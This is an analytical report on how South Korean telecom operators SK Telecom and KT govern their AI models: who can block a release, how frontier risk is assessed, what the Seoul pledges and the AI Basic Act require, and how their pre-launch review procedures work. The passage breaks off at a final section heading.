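# Responsible AI governance at SK Telecom and KT

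## The two operators, their models and how to judge a frontier-risk review

SK Telecom and KT are two of the three companies that run South Korea's mobile networks. Both also build large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and both sell or embed models from foreign partners. Both began to write rules for this work in 2024. SK Telecom adopted a set of principles called T.H.E. AI in March, and KT founded a Responsible AI Center (RAIC) in April.

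An AI governance body is any team, officer or committee inside a company with a stated duty to set rules for AI or review it. It can keep the company within the law and help it avoid bad publicity. It can also look for severe dangers in the models themselves, which is harder and needs different tools. How much of this second job a telecom operator has to do depends first on what it builds.

### SK Telecom and A.X

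SK Telecom's models are called A.X. The company builds the large ones under the "Sovereign AI foundation model" project, in which the government funds Korean teams to train their own models and drops the weaker teams after each evaluation. The first of these, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026). In July 2026 SK Telecom released its successor, A.X K2, with 688 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token (a word or a piece of one), about 33 billion parameters in either case.

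By SK Telecom's own measurements, A.X K2 beats its predecessor by an average of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, but its results are uneven. SK Telecom reports on the model's download page, *A.X K2*, that it scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 9.3%, against 29.1% for the best model in the comparison. SK Telecom calls the model's agentic performance (the ability to carry out tasks with tools over many steps) moderate.

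Anyone can download A.X K2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and use it commercially. SK Telecom has put a lightweight version into its consumer assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"). The assistant has more than ten million users, according to RTTNews' *SK Telecom Launches Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*. Another lightweight version helps staff at the chipmaker SK hynix draft documents. SK Telecom has also worked with the defence ministry to prepare three compressed versions of A.X K1 for units of the army, navy, air force and marines. It is considering using its models in biology too.

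A.X K2 was still SK Telecom's current large model in late October 2026. 이데일리's *SKT, 수학 난제 풀어 독파모 추론 성능 높인다...서울대·KAIST와 협업* (2026) reports that the company enlisted mathematicians and AI researchers at that time to improve its reasoning before a third state evaluation, which runs to January 2027. The next model is to reach the trillion-parameter range. Kim Tae-yoon, who heads the work, said it should improve in areas including agentic reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"*. Cybersecurity skill is useful to a telecom operator, but it is also one of the skills that frontier laboratories test for danger.

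### KT and Mi:dm

KT's model family is called Mi:dm. Digital Today dates the first version to 2023, but KT's own timeline dates it to May 2024. The models are much smaller than A.X. Mi:dm 2.0, released in July 2025, has a Base version with 11.5 billion parameters and a Mini version with 2.3 billion. KT's aim was a model that had absorbed Korean values and common sense along with the language, and it offers both versions for free download under the MIT licence (*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models*, 2026). Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro followed with 32 billion parameters. KT intends it for businesses that want to analyse long documents and connect the model to their own tools (*Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro*, 2026).

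The newest version is Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. *업스테이지 이어 KT도 '오픈라우터' 입성…국산 AI 모델 글로벌 진출 확대* (서, 2026) reports that the model was listed by 13 November 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform where developers rent many companies' models through one interface, at $0.20 per million input tokens. KT presented the model on 30 November, and the headline of 이데일리's *KT, 추론·코딩 성능 강화한 자체 AI 신모델 연내 출시* (2026) still placed the launch in the coming weeks. Developers could therefore pay to use the model more than two weeks before KT showed it to the Korean press, so a review timed to the official launch would have come too late.

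KT distributes other companies' AI models as much as it develops its own. Kim (2026), in *KT Processes 500 Billion AI Tokens on OpenRouter*, reported that KT runs seven models on OpenRouter, two from other Korean firms and four from abroad (Google, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA), and that the seven together processed 500 billion tokens in a month. 민 (2026), in *KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출시… AI 엮어 검색서 실행까지*, described KT's plan for its next consumer service, the government-backed "AI for Everyone". KT plans to open the service to the whole country in December 2026, send each request to whichever of several Korean models suits it, and later let the service make bookings and purchases.

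### Frontier risk and ordinary harm

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from a highly capable general-purpose model. The usual examples are help with mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. A consumer AI service mostly goes wrong in smaller ways, such as leaking a customer's personal data, treating one group worse than another, insulting someone or giving bad medical advice. For an operator with millions of subscribers, these ordinary harms are much more likely, and a governance body that prevents them does worthwhile work.

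A company can find many ordinary harms by watching a service in use and correcting it after the first complaints, but this does not address frontier risk. With a severe capability, one user succeeding once may be enough to cause the damage, and this may happen before anyone complains. The capability also belongs to the model rather than the service, so a shopping assistant and a hacking tool can run on the same weights (the file of trained parameters).

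The tests also differ, and this difference is what most easily misleads readers of company safety reports. Developers often publish an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer from a model. Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. One can provide only what is in a school textbook, while the other could guide a laboratory through the difficult steps. Both have an attack success rate of 2%, but only the second is a frontier risk. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure how much help each model can give when it answers, preferably with its safeguards switched off.

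Several leading laboratories have published a frontier safety framework, a document that names dangerous capability levels, explains how the developer tests for them and commits the developer to an action when a model reaches one. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule this level out for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

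OpenAI still began the rollout two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Whether that was cautious enough is debatable, but the test finding did change which users received which capabilities. One would look for the same link between tests and release decisions in the review of any company, even one whose models are much weaker than Astra.

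### The two Seoul pledges

The AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024 produced two company pledges whose names are easy to confuse.

KT joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and SK Telecom appears to have signed it too. KT's *Responsible AI Report* (2024) describes the pledge as a voluntary commitment and names Microsoft, Samsung Electronics and Anthropic among the other signatories. Companies that sign it commit to the broad aims of developing AI responsibly, supporting innovation and sharing the benefits widely. The pledge does not require them to define dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model.

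The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more specific. Signatories promise to assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain what they will do if a model reaches one. If they cannot keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in the assessment. These commitments are also voluntary, but outsiders can check whether a signatory has published its thresholds.

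Sixteen companies signed the Commitments at the summit, and a few more had joined by early 2025. The signatories include two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, but not SK Telecom or KT. The three companies that KT names alongside itself on the Business Pledge signed both the Pledge and the Commitments.

The operators' absence from the Commitments in 2024 does not mean much by itself, because the Commitments address developers of frontier models and A.X K1 was still well over a year away. It matters more now that SK Telecom describes its own work as engineering at frontier scale. Neither operator has made the one public promise from Seoul that could require it to stop a release.

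### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, addresses some of the issues that the pledges leave open. It sets different duties for different kinds of AI.

High-impact AI is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields that the law lists, such as healthcare, energy, hiring, lending and public services. A company that provides it must run a risk-management plan, be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, make sure people can supervise the system, and document all this. For generative AI, the main duty is disclosure. Providers must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label the output, with a clearer notice if it could be mistaken for real. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, and the maximum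 fine is 30 million won, which is very little for either operator.

The part closest to frontier risk requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of cumulative training compute and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

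A.X K2 is nowhere near that. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. SK Telecom (2026), in *A.X K2 Technical Report*, gives 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens, so the sum is

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24,

or about a sixtieth of the threshold. (For A.X K1 the company stated a compute budget of about 2.5 × 10^24.) The estimate leaves out the later training stages, but these would have to be enormous to close a sixtyfold gap. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, and A.X K2 falls below that line too.

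A trillion-parameter successor would not necessarily reach 10^26, because the formula counts active parameters, not total ones. With 33 billion active parameters, SK Telecom would need about 500 trillion training tokens to get there. KT's Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, with 12 billion, would need nearly three times as many. For the foreseeable future, then, anything either company does about frontier risk in its own models will be voluntary.

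There is a respectable case that SK Telecom and KT need not do anything about frontier risk. Both companies' models trail the best ones, and someone with bad intentions can already download a stronger model elsewhere. In SK Telecom's own comparison, A.X K2 scored 85.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the open model Kimi-K2.6 scored 91.1%. On this view, one more open model adds little danger, and a telecom operator's safety staff should spend their time on privacy and fraud.

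The argument is reasonable for Mi:dm 2.0 Mini but weaker for models further up the range. Compute is a poor guide to capability. A.X K2 far outperforms A.X K1, although SK Telecom trained it on fewer tokens with the same number of active parameters. The company also cannot recall an open model if a dangerous use comes to light later, and anyone who downloads the weights can train away the safety behaviour. Somebody also has to establish that each new model is weaker than the best, and scores in mathematics and Korean do not establish this for biology or hacking. A short set of capability tests before each large release would be enough, with a written rule for what happens if the results are worse than expected. This would cost little compared with training A.X K2, for which SK Telecom gives a schedule of 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips.

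### Six questions for a governance body

Almost every company's principles mention safety, so they are a poor guide to any of this. The following questions are about powers, tests and evidence.

1. Can someone stop a release? A committee that advises is different from an officer who can refuse. The best evidence is a named post with the written power to block a launch, or a case in which it did. It also matters whether that person answers to the executives whose product is waiting.

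2. Must base models be reviewed as well as services? Many company procedures start when a product team proposes a service. A.X K2 reached the public as a file on a download site and Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro as an entry on a developer platform, so a procedure that covers only services could miss both.

3. Do the criteria name severe-harm capabilities? "Safety" and "reliability" are too broad to count. A reviewer needs something closer to "gives substantial help in making a biological weapon" or "carries out a cyberattack without human guidance", since a checklist that lacks such an entry gives nobody a reason to look.

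4. Are those capabilities tested? Refusal tests are part of the answer, but only part, for the reason given by the two models with the same attack success rate. For an open model, the tester should also try the version that an attacker would have, with any guardrail (a separate filter on inputs and outputs) removed and the refusals trained away.

5. Does a result trigger a stated action? The company should fix the threshold and the response before it sees the score. Otherwise the people who want to launch will be deciding what a bad result means just when they most want a good one.

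6. Can outsiders verify any of it? Published test methods, independent testers with real access and external audits all help, provided that they cover the right thing. The government's evaluation of A.X K2 in August 2026 is a useful warning. Of its 100 points, 15 came from a benchmark run by a state agency across seven areas, of which safety was one, and SK Telecom earned the top score of 13.4, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points in a hundred, and a combined score for mathematics, Korean and safety tells an outsider almost nothing about the last.

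The first five questions are about what a company does, which may well be more than it publishes. If the public record contains nothing on one of them, the fair answer is "not shown" rather than "no". The sixth question is about the public record itself, so if nothing is published, the answer is "no".

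## Who can approve or stop an AI release at SK Telecom and KT

At KT, senior executives look at the remaining risks of an AI model or service and decide whether to launch it. SK Telecom has published principles, a code of conduct and the name of the executive in charge of AI governance, but its announcements contain no rule on who can refuse a release. Both companies reorganised in the first week of December 2026, and press accounts of the changes do not mention AI review. The latest firm evidence on who runs AI review is therefore from October 2026 for SK Telecom and April 2026 for KT.

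The two companies have described these bodies:

| Body | Answers to | Members | Published power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom task force, January 2024 | Head of external cooperation | AI technology and service units | None; it prepared the rules |
| SK Telecom AI governance team, by early 2025 | Chief Growth Officer | Not published | None |
| SK Telecom chief privacy officer (CPO), in charge since December 2025 | CEO | One executive; number of staff not published | None |
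| KT Responsible AI Center (RAIC), April 2024 | Chief Responsible AI Officer (CRAIO), whose own superior KT does not name | A policy team and a technology team | Assesses risks; high-risk releases wait |
| KT internal committee and working group | Not published | KT staff, not named | Review and advice |
| KT external advisory committee | Not published | Academics, start-ups, industry experts | Review and advice |
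| KT Deployment Safety Board, by 2025 | Not published | Top executives | Reviews AI before launch; management decides |
| ESG Committee of KT's board | KT's board | Directors | Receives reports |

### SK Telecom: from external affairs to privacy

SK Telecom adopted a set of human-centred "AI values" in 2021, but it announced an organisation to oversee them only in January 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Forms Dedicated Team and Advisory Panel* reports that the company planned to write standards for staff who develop and run AI, choose a unit to be responsible for governance, and set up a process for checking and correcting AI. A task force from AI units across the company would do the work under Jeong Jae-heon, then head of external cooperation, a post that covered legal affairs and ESG (environmental, social and governance matters). SK Telecom also promised an advisory group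 of outsiders from universities and industry. Press reports of the company's later steps do not mention this group, so it is unclear whether it ever met.

Jeong said that AI governance would help the company carry out its "AI pyramid strategy", its plan to grow through AI. Companies often justify safety work this way, and it can help get the work funded. But if a review goes badly, a body that exists to support a strategy will find it awkward to delay the strategy's main product.

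SK Telecom presented its T.H.E. AI principles at its shareholders' meeting in March 2024. The name is short for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics". According to ZDNet Korea (2026), "Telco" refers to connection and trust built on telecom technology, "Humanity" to diversity, inclusion and human welfare, and "Ethics" to transparent decisions and ethical responsibility. In October 2024, the company turned the principles into an AI Code of Conduct. Under the code, staff are to apply the company's experience with customer data to AI services, keep AI free of bias so that no group of users falls behind, and respect non-discrimination and non-violence when they build AI.

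SK Telecom wrote the code into its company regulations, and all employees pledged to follow it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Presents 'Responsible AI' Code of Conduct*. A regulation carries more weight than a principle because an employer can hold staff to it. But this one covers how employees should behave, so an engineer who trains a model carefully and without bias has arguably followed it, even if the finished model can break into computer networks. The published summary doesn't assign anyone to judge the model itself.

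Two Asia Business Daily reports differ on when a permanent team replaced the task force. *SK Telecom Leads Global AI Companies by Establishing AI Governance* (December 2024) describes a dedicated organisation under the Chief Growth Officer as already in place. *SKT Introduces Governance for Safe AI* (2025), published three months later, dates the team's launch to "earlier this year". Both reports concern Jeong, who by then was Chief Growth Officer and also kept his earlier title.

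The dates probably differ because of the corporate calendar. SK Telecom announced its 2027 organisation in December 2026, and if it did the same two years earlier, a team created on paper in December 2024 would have started work in January 2025. The 2025 article also calls the new team a "task force" in its subheading, so the team may have been confused with the older body. Whichever date is right, Jeong was in charge throughout, with a temporary task force for most or all of 2024. SK Telecom obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, in April 2024, presumably while the task force still ran AI governance.

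Jeong became chief executive in 2025. He is a lawyer who joined SK Telecom in 2020 to head its legal group, and *AX 대전환 목표…정재헌 SKT CEO의 청사진* lists the establishment of AI governance among his qualifications for the top job. Because he wrote the AI rules, his promotion should help whoever enforces them. However, he also has to show that SK Telecom can make money from AI, so he has a stake on both sides of any argument about a launch.

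In December 2025 SK Telecom put its chief privacy officer (CPO), Cha Hobum, in charge of AI governance. Some English news pages mistakenly expand CPO as "Chief Product Officer", which would mean that the people who sell AI also review it. ZDNet Korea reports that the company said it made the change to connect user privacy protection with AI governance. SK Telecom had leaked customer data that year. The arrangement was still in place in late October 2026, when the company published an AI Governance Report and 심's *SKT, AI 거버넌스 보고서 발간…AI 에이전트 관리 기준 담아* quoted Cha as CPO.

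Cha appears to have left the post less than six weeks later. *SKT, 따로 돌던 '성장기어' 하나로…통신-AI 묶어 성장 가속* (박, 2026) lists Kim Do-yeop as CPO and head of the GC division in SK Telecom's organisation for 2027. The article does not mention AI governance, but Kim has probably inherited the duty because SK Telecom had assigned it to the CPO's office.

If he has, the new structure gives him some independence, because his division reports directly to Jeong. The units that develop and sell AI report to a new head of business, Han Myung-jin, who runs both the telecom and AI sides. Under Han, Yoo Kyung-sang is responsible for the sovereign foundation model project and for a national project called "frontier AI". The CPO therefore does not work for the executives seeking to release a model. If he objected to the next A.X model, the dispute would go to Jeong, the first person above both sides.

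It is much less clear that a CPO could win such a dispute. SK Telecom has announced what he oversees but has not said what he can refuse. He would also face an outside deadline, because the state evaluation ends in January. A delay of a few weeks might matter little for an ordinary product, but here SK Telecom could lose its place in the foundation-model project. The officer would need clear written authority to insist on a delay, or a chief executive willing to accept that loss.

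### KT: a centre, two committees and a safety board

KT adopted its ASTRI principles in March 2024 and founded the RAIC a month later. In KT's ESG report (2024), then chief executive Kim Young-shub presented the centre as a response to growing worry about AI's ethical and social side effects. Its task was to build a governance system to keep AI in line with society's values.

KT's AI principles, called ASTRI, cover accountability, sustainability, transparency, reliability and inclusivity. Most of them are broad. Sustainability includes carbon emissions, for example, and reliability includes preparing for potential risks. KT's October 2024 report does contain one firm limit, under accountability: AI is not to make the final decision on issues that affect human life. KT based the principles partly on an earlier declaration with Chinese and Japanese operators, and discussed them with academics,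 industry experts and Microsoft. Microsoft is also one of KT's main AI partners, so a supplier had a say in KT's AI principles.

KT's first CRAIO was Soonmin Bae, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT. KT says it was the first South Korean telecom company to create such a post. Bae stayed in research while holding it. In an interview from about autumn 2025, *Advancing Responsible AI*, published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes her as both CRAIO and director of KT's AI Future Lab.

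KT published an organisation chart of its AI governance in 2024 and a simpler one in 2025. In the 2024 chart, the RAIC develops policy and technology and puts both into practice. Beside it is a Responsible AI Committee, split into an internal half with a working group and an external half for academics and people from the public and private sectors. In the 2025 chart, the CRAIO heads the centre, with policy and technology under her, and the two committees review and advise. Neither chart shows which executive the CRAIO reports to, though that reporting line matters most for her independence.

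GSMA describes the policy team at KT's centre as responsible for ethics guidelines, governance and regulation, and the technology team as responsible for assessing and reducing risks in practice. Tests for dangerous capabilities would belong with the technology team. A centre with only policy staff would have to rely on what developers say a model can do. SK Telecom has not described a comparable technical team under its CPO.

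The centre is small, though. KT's 2024 report ends with a list of eight people, from Bae down to an associate researcher. The list may credit only those who worked on the report, but it gives an idea of the centre's size. KT has since spread the work to its product teams. Bae told the GSMA that each team must name its own responsible-AI officer, who takes the product through an impact assessment and a safety evaluation before the final review. These officers know their products well, but they belong to the teams that want to launch them.

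According to the 2024 report, if the RAIC's process finds that a system has both high risk and high potential for misuse, KT postpones the release until it has reduced the risks and the system is sufficiently safe. In the Korean version of the rule in its next ESG report, KT (2025) requires action if either is high, though this difference may only be a matter of translation. KT does not define "high" or "sufficiently safe" in either report, which leaves a lot of discretion to the people applying the rule.

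According to the 2025 report, management receives the potential risks and the results of evaluating them, then decides whether to launch. In her interview, Bae described what seems to be the same step, which she called the Deployment Safety Board, and said it brings critical AI decisions to top executives. She added that product teams now think about AI risks in advance instead of asking for approval afterwards, which suggests that some teams used to ask afterwards.

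There is a good argument for leaving the decision with executives, who can delay a product and enforce the delay. Product teams may stop bringing difficult cases to an ethics officer who has a formal veto but no allies. But executives also have sales targets and launch dates to meet, so it matters how the board handles disagreement. KT does not explain in these documents who chairs the board, whether the CRAIO has a vote, or whether her objection alone can delay a launch.

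GSMA's *Executive Sponsorship* makes a stronger claim for Bae, crediting the CRAIO with "genuine AI decision-making authority", but this phrase is not good evidence that she can veto a release. GSMA's longer article on KT also mentions authority, yet it describes her job as coordinating AI projects, guiding them and influencing the outcome, all of which she could do without the power to stop a launch. GSMA also presents KT as a model for other operators, and neither article gives an example of a release that Bae stopped or delayed.

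### What happened to KT's centre in 2026

KT reorganised twice in 2026, and it is unclear from press accounts of these changes what happened to the RAIC or the CRAIO post.

The first reorganisation came on 31 March, the day shareholders appointed Park Yoon-young as chief executive. Park cut the number of executive-level units by about 30% and replaced all the department heads who reported directly to the chief executive. He also separated AI research from IT and rebuilt it as the AX Future Technology Institute. (AX is Korean business shorthand for "AI transformation", which means reworking a company around AI. Selling this to other companies is now central to KT's plans.) The detailed reports on the changes in ZDNet Korea (2026) and The Asia Business Daily's *KT 박윤영호 첫 조직·인사 개편…임원 30% 축소·AX 성장 무게* (2026) don't mention responsible AI.

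The centre remained after this round. On 28 April KT issued a statement on its responsible-AI work, in which it cited the RAIC and said it still ran the external advisory committee. Digital Today's report on the statement quoted Bae and still gave Bae's title as CRAIO, which is the last clear evidence of the post.

On 4 December Park reorganised again. KT cut the number of executives and staff in the grade just below them by about 25%, according to 안 (2026), in *KT, 경영임원·상무보 25% 줄였다⋯'젊은 리더' 전진 배치(종합)*. The AX Future Technology Institute stayed under Choi Jeong-gyu, who had led the agentic-AI group at LG AI Research before he joined KT in March. It has three laboratories, for frontier AI, agentic AI and AX data, according to 박 (2026), in *KT 'AX' 사업조직 전면 개편..."필사즉생 필생즉사"*. The AI Future Lab that Bae directed is not one of them, so KT has closed it, renamed it or moved it elsewhere. Again,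 neither report mentions the RAIC, nor does Segye Ilbo's longer article on the announcement, *KT 젊어진다… 세대교체 내세워 ‘확실한 성장’ 나선다*.

The evidence shows that the RAIC and its CRAIO existed at the end of April 2026, but their present status is unknown. A centre of perhaps eight people could have carried on through both reorganisations without anyone outside noticing, because companies announce what they change and reporters write about the divisions with the largest budgets. However, two rounds of cuts to executive posts are a real threat to a small office led by an executive.

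The uncertainty comes at a bad time, because "AI for Everyone" is due to launch the same month. In the December reorganisation, KT made its AX business division responsible for commercialising the service and developing its AI platforms. The division's new head, Kim Won-tae, is known for selling to public bodies and banks, and KT said the reorganisation was meant to get real results from AX. Customers and regulators could not tell from the announcements which executive would present the service's risks to management, though none of this shows that KT will skip its review.

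### What reaches the boards

KT reports the main matters concerning responsible AI to its board's ESG Committee, according to its 2025 report. This at least gives directors a reason to question management's decisions. KT does not explain how often the committee meets on AI, what counts as a main matter, or whether reports arrive before a launch. If the committee hears of a risky release only afterwards, it can change the rules for the next one, but it cannot recall an open model.

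The press reports on SK Telecom's AI governance describe no role for its board, but such reports rarely name board committees, which companies usually disclose in a sustainability or annual report. The closest public commitment concerns personal data. On 28 September 2026, Jeong, Park and the head of the third operator, LG Uplus, signed a joint declaration with the Personal Information Protection Commission, the state's privacy regulator. 안 (2026), in *"개인정보 보호, CEO가 직접 챙긴다"…개보위, 이통3사 실태점검 추진(종합)*, reports that the three companies are to strengthen a system in which the chief executive and the board take direct responsibility for protecting personal data.

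The declaration could bring some AI matters to SK Telecom's board, because the same officer has handled both subjects. A leak through a chatbot would clearly qualify, but a model that was good at finding flaws in other companies' servers would reach the board only if someone at SK Telecom chose to bring it up.

### Growth, privacy or research

In 2024 and 2025, SK Telecom's AI governance was in practice handled by the people who deal with regulators, shareholders and the press. Despite the word "Growth" in the title, Jeong was a lawyer whose portfolio included ESG, not a sales executive, and the head of ESG innovation spoke for the code of conduct in October 2024. Such people are good at spotting what could embarrass a company or break a rule. They were also led by a president, which is true of few safety teams. Their weakness was technical. Nothing in the published descriptions of the team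 suggests that its members could examine a model, so they would have learned about a dangerous capability only if the developers told them.

There is a stronger case for the move to privacy. Privacy officers are used to reviewing products before they are built, and SK Telecom applies a "privacy by design" rule from the planning stage of each service. The law also supports their work. The commission that regulates privacy is working on a plan to inspect the operators' data protection and publish the results, and an amended law with heavier duties takes effect in March 2027. SK Telecom is spending 700 billion won on information security over five years, so the subject has support from senior management.

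But a privacy officer looks for harm to the people whose data the company holds. If SK Telecom prepares to release another open model, the CPO can ask whether the training data contained personal information and whether the model might repeat it. If the answers are satisfactory, he has no further privacy reason to object, even if the model can write working attack code. *SKT, 개인정보 보호 사내 캠페인…'프라이버시 퍼스트' 강화* (심) shows that SK Telecom already describes its system for managing internal AI agents, from development to shutdown, as a way to control risks to personal data. An agent could also do damage that doesn't involve personal data, such as deleting a network configuration.

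The regulator's attention may make this worse. If inspectors examine an office's data work but nobody examines its AI work, a sensible manager with too few staff will assign them to data. At the September meeting, the operators told the commission that they were short of security specialists and found it hard to attract more.

KT separates privacy from AI review more than SK Telecom does. The information security office that Park created in March 2026 handles privacy, and in April KT hired Kim Chang-o as a separate CPO to take over that role from a security chief who had been doing both jobs, according to ZDNet Korea's *KT, 새 CPO 영입...김창오 과기정통부 PM 스카우트* (2026). As far as is known, AI review stayed with the RAIC. This separation frees the AI reviewers to consider harms unrelated to personal data, but leaves them without a privacy office's legal authority.

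Bae's two jobs also connected KT's AI review to research, which is the most useful connection for frontier risk. Researchers can examine a base model months before a product team has a use for it. They know which capabilities have improved and can build tests for capabilities that nobody has thought to put on a checklist. Lawyers and privacy officers would need technical help to do this.

A laboratory director who is also the company's chief reviewer is less independent, because she may have to judge work by her own staff or by colleagues she needs the next day. KT's developers have also been under pressure. The company failed to qualify for the government's foundation-model project, and its Mi:dm models drew less interest than expected, as Digital Today reported when Park took over. A reviewer who delayed the next Mi:dm would be delaying the model her colleagues hoped would help them recover.

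SK Telecom could get much of the benefit of both arrangements with fairly small changes. Its CPO already reports to the chief executive rather than to the developers. The company would have to lend him a few engineers who can test a model, extend his remit in writing beyond personal data, and let his refusal of a release stand unless Jeong overruled it in writing. KT would first have to say whether it still has a CRAIO.

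## How an AI service is reviewed before launch

Whoever approves a release at SK Telecom or KT relies on the findings of the company's reviewers. SK Telecom runs its reviews through the AI Governance Portal, an internal system opened in September 2025. KT follows a risk process that it first published in October 2024. Both procedures suit consumer services better than models released on their own, which SK Telecom's may not cover at all.

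### SK Telecom's AI Governance Portal

A review begins when a developer registers a new AI project on the portal and answers automatic questions. DigitalToday gives three examples: whether the AI handles customer data, whether it will be used in healthcare or finance, and whether it could generate deepfakes. The portal uses the answers to assign a risk rating and produce a checklist, which is longer for riskier projects. SK Telecom's public descriptions leave out the number of risk levels, the boundaries between them and the checklist items for each level.

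The business team behind the service then fills in the checklist. The full checklist has more than 60 items in four areas: reliability, diversity and inclusion, decision transparency, and ethical responsibility, according to 아시아경제's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'*. These areas closely follow the T.H.E. AI principles, so the team is assessing its own service against them.

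The AI Governance Team and a Red Team check the business team's work. Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. Members of both groups come from technology, service and governance, and they comment on technical defects, copyright, biased answers and other risks. The Red Team also looks for weaknesses in the service and can require the business team to deal with them, although 아시아경제 does not report what happens if the business team disagrees or runs out of time. The Red Team is the closest thing SK Telecom has described to the technical half of KT's centre, but its size and place in the company are not public.

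The review's main weakness is that it relies heavily on the business team's own answers. These determine the risk rating, which sets the length of the checklist, and the Red Team starts its analysis from the completed self-assessment. Suppose a team trains a service on call transcripts after removing the names. It may honestly answer that it does not handle customer data, although the transcripts still contain addresses and account details. The team then gets a short checklist, and the reviewers see nothing in the completed form that would lead them to look at the transcripts, so the mistake passes through both stages.

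It makes sense to let teams score themselves first, because they know the product and a small central group could not examine every project from scratch. SK Telecom could keep self-scoring and still catch many of the errors if reviewers rated a random sample of projects without seeing the team's answers. If the two ratings often differed, the company would know that its questions were unclear or that teams were scoring themselves too generously.

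The checks are supposed to continue after launch, through daily operation, incident handling and later improvements. ZDNet Korea (2025) reports that a dashboard shows the results, which makes it easier to follow up on problems. A team should be less likely to forget a promised fix when the governance team can see that it is still open.

It is not clear what triggers a new check, such as a fixed date, a complaint or a new version of the service. The most important case is a change of model. If a team moves its chatbot from A.X K1 to A.X K2, customers may see the same name and screen, but the earlier test results no longer apply. A rule that reopens the review after any change of model would deal with this, and SK Telecom may already have one.

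SK Telecom upgraded the portal's procedures in January 2026, when the AI Basic Act came into force. It also started an internal campaign called "Good AI" and gave staff a simple summary of the law and of their privacy duties. The aim was to make AI governance part of everyone's daily work, according to DigitalToday's report on the campaign. The report does not describe the changes to the portal.

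The three known questions suggest that the portal sorts projects largely by the legal problems they could cause. The question about customer data matches privacy law, and the other two match the AI Basic Act's high-impact fields and its labelling rules. The company's AI Governance Report of October 2026 supports this reading, as customer data use and privacy protection are the core criteria in the company's reviews of AI services, according to 전 (2026), in *일 잘하는 AI, 안심하고 맡길 수 있도록...SKT, 사내 에이전트까지 ‘국제인증’*.

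### KT's risk process

KT starts by defining the risks, which its 2024 report describes as listing and sorting the problems that users may encounter with an AI model, then guiding internal teams towards measures that limit the damage. KT then assesses the model or service. If the risk is low, KT releases it and keeps monitoring it. If the risk is high, the release has to wait. The assessment includes red teaming, and KT said it worked with an independent red team to get a more varied and objective diagnosis. SK Telecom's Red Team, by contrast, appears to consist of its own staff.

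KT then tries to reduce the risks at several points in development. Its developers clean and manage the training data, and they train and evaluate the model for safety. They also control the system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) and filter the model's output. Other tools are meant to keep the system working properly under attack.

If KT removes dangerous or private material from the training data, everyone who later uses the model benefits, but an output filter protects only people who use the model through a service that has the filter. Since KT offers some Mi:dm models for free download, a reviewer would need to know which measures had made the model safe enough to release.

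KT promised to publish an AI Model Card when it deploys a model, listing the model's intended and inappropriate uses, its expected risks, KT's response to those risks and the model's limitations. KT also said it would monitor the system intensively after launch. The card can help business customers avoid using a model for something KT did not intend. It is also the part of the process that outsiders can most easily check. But it comes after the decision to release the model, so even a frank card is not evidence that anyone considered withholding it.

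In October 2024, much of this was still planned. KT wrote that it was "in the process of establishing" its internal evaluation process and would improve its guidelines after its external committee had reviewed them. GSMA later described a mandatory review before deployment that assesses every AI system for ethics and risk. In October 2025, KT published a technical report on managing risk from development to operation. Two months later, according to DigitalToday, it described how it evaluates the social impact and safety of its own models. It has also made AI ethics training compulsory for all staff, including those of affiliates and partner companies.

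GSMA's praise is weak evidence that every product is reviewed. But a compulsory review is a clear commitment, and a KT manager who found that a team had launched without one could cite the rule.

The 2024 report did not name the person or body that postpones a high-risk release, though by 2025 management made the launch decision. Neither KT's accounts of the process nor GSMA's articles mention a release that KT postponed. There may have been one, since companies seldom announce that a product is late because it was unsafe. Teams may also fix the worst problems before anyone has to order a delay. One documented case, even with the product's name removed, would be better evidence that KT applies the rule than another description of it.

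### What review figures would show

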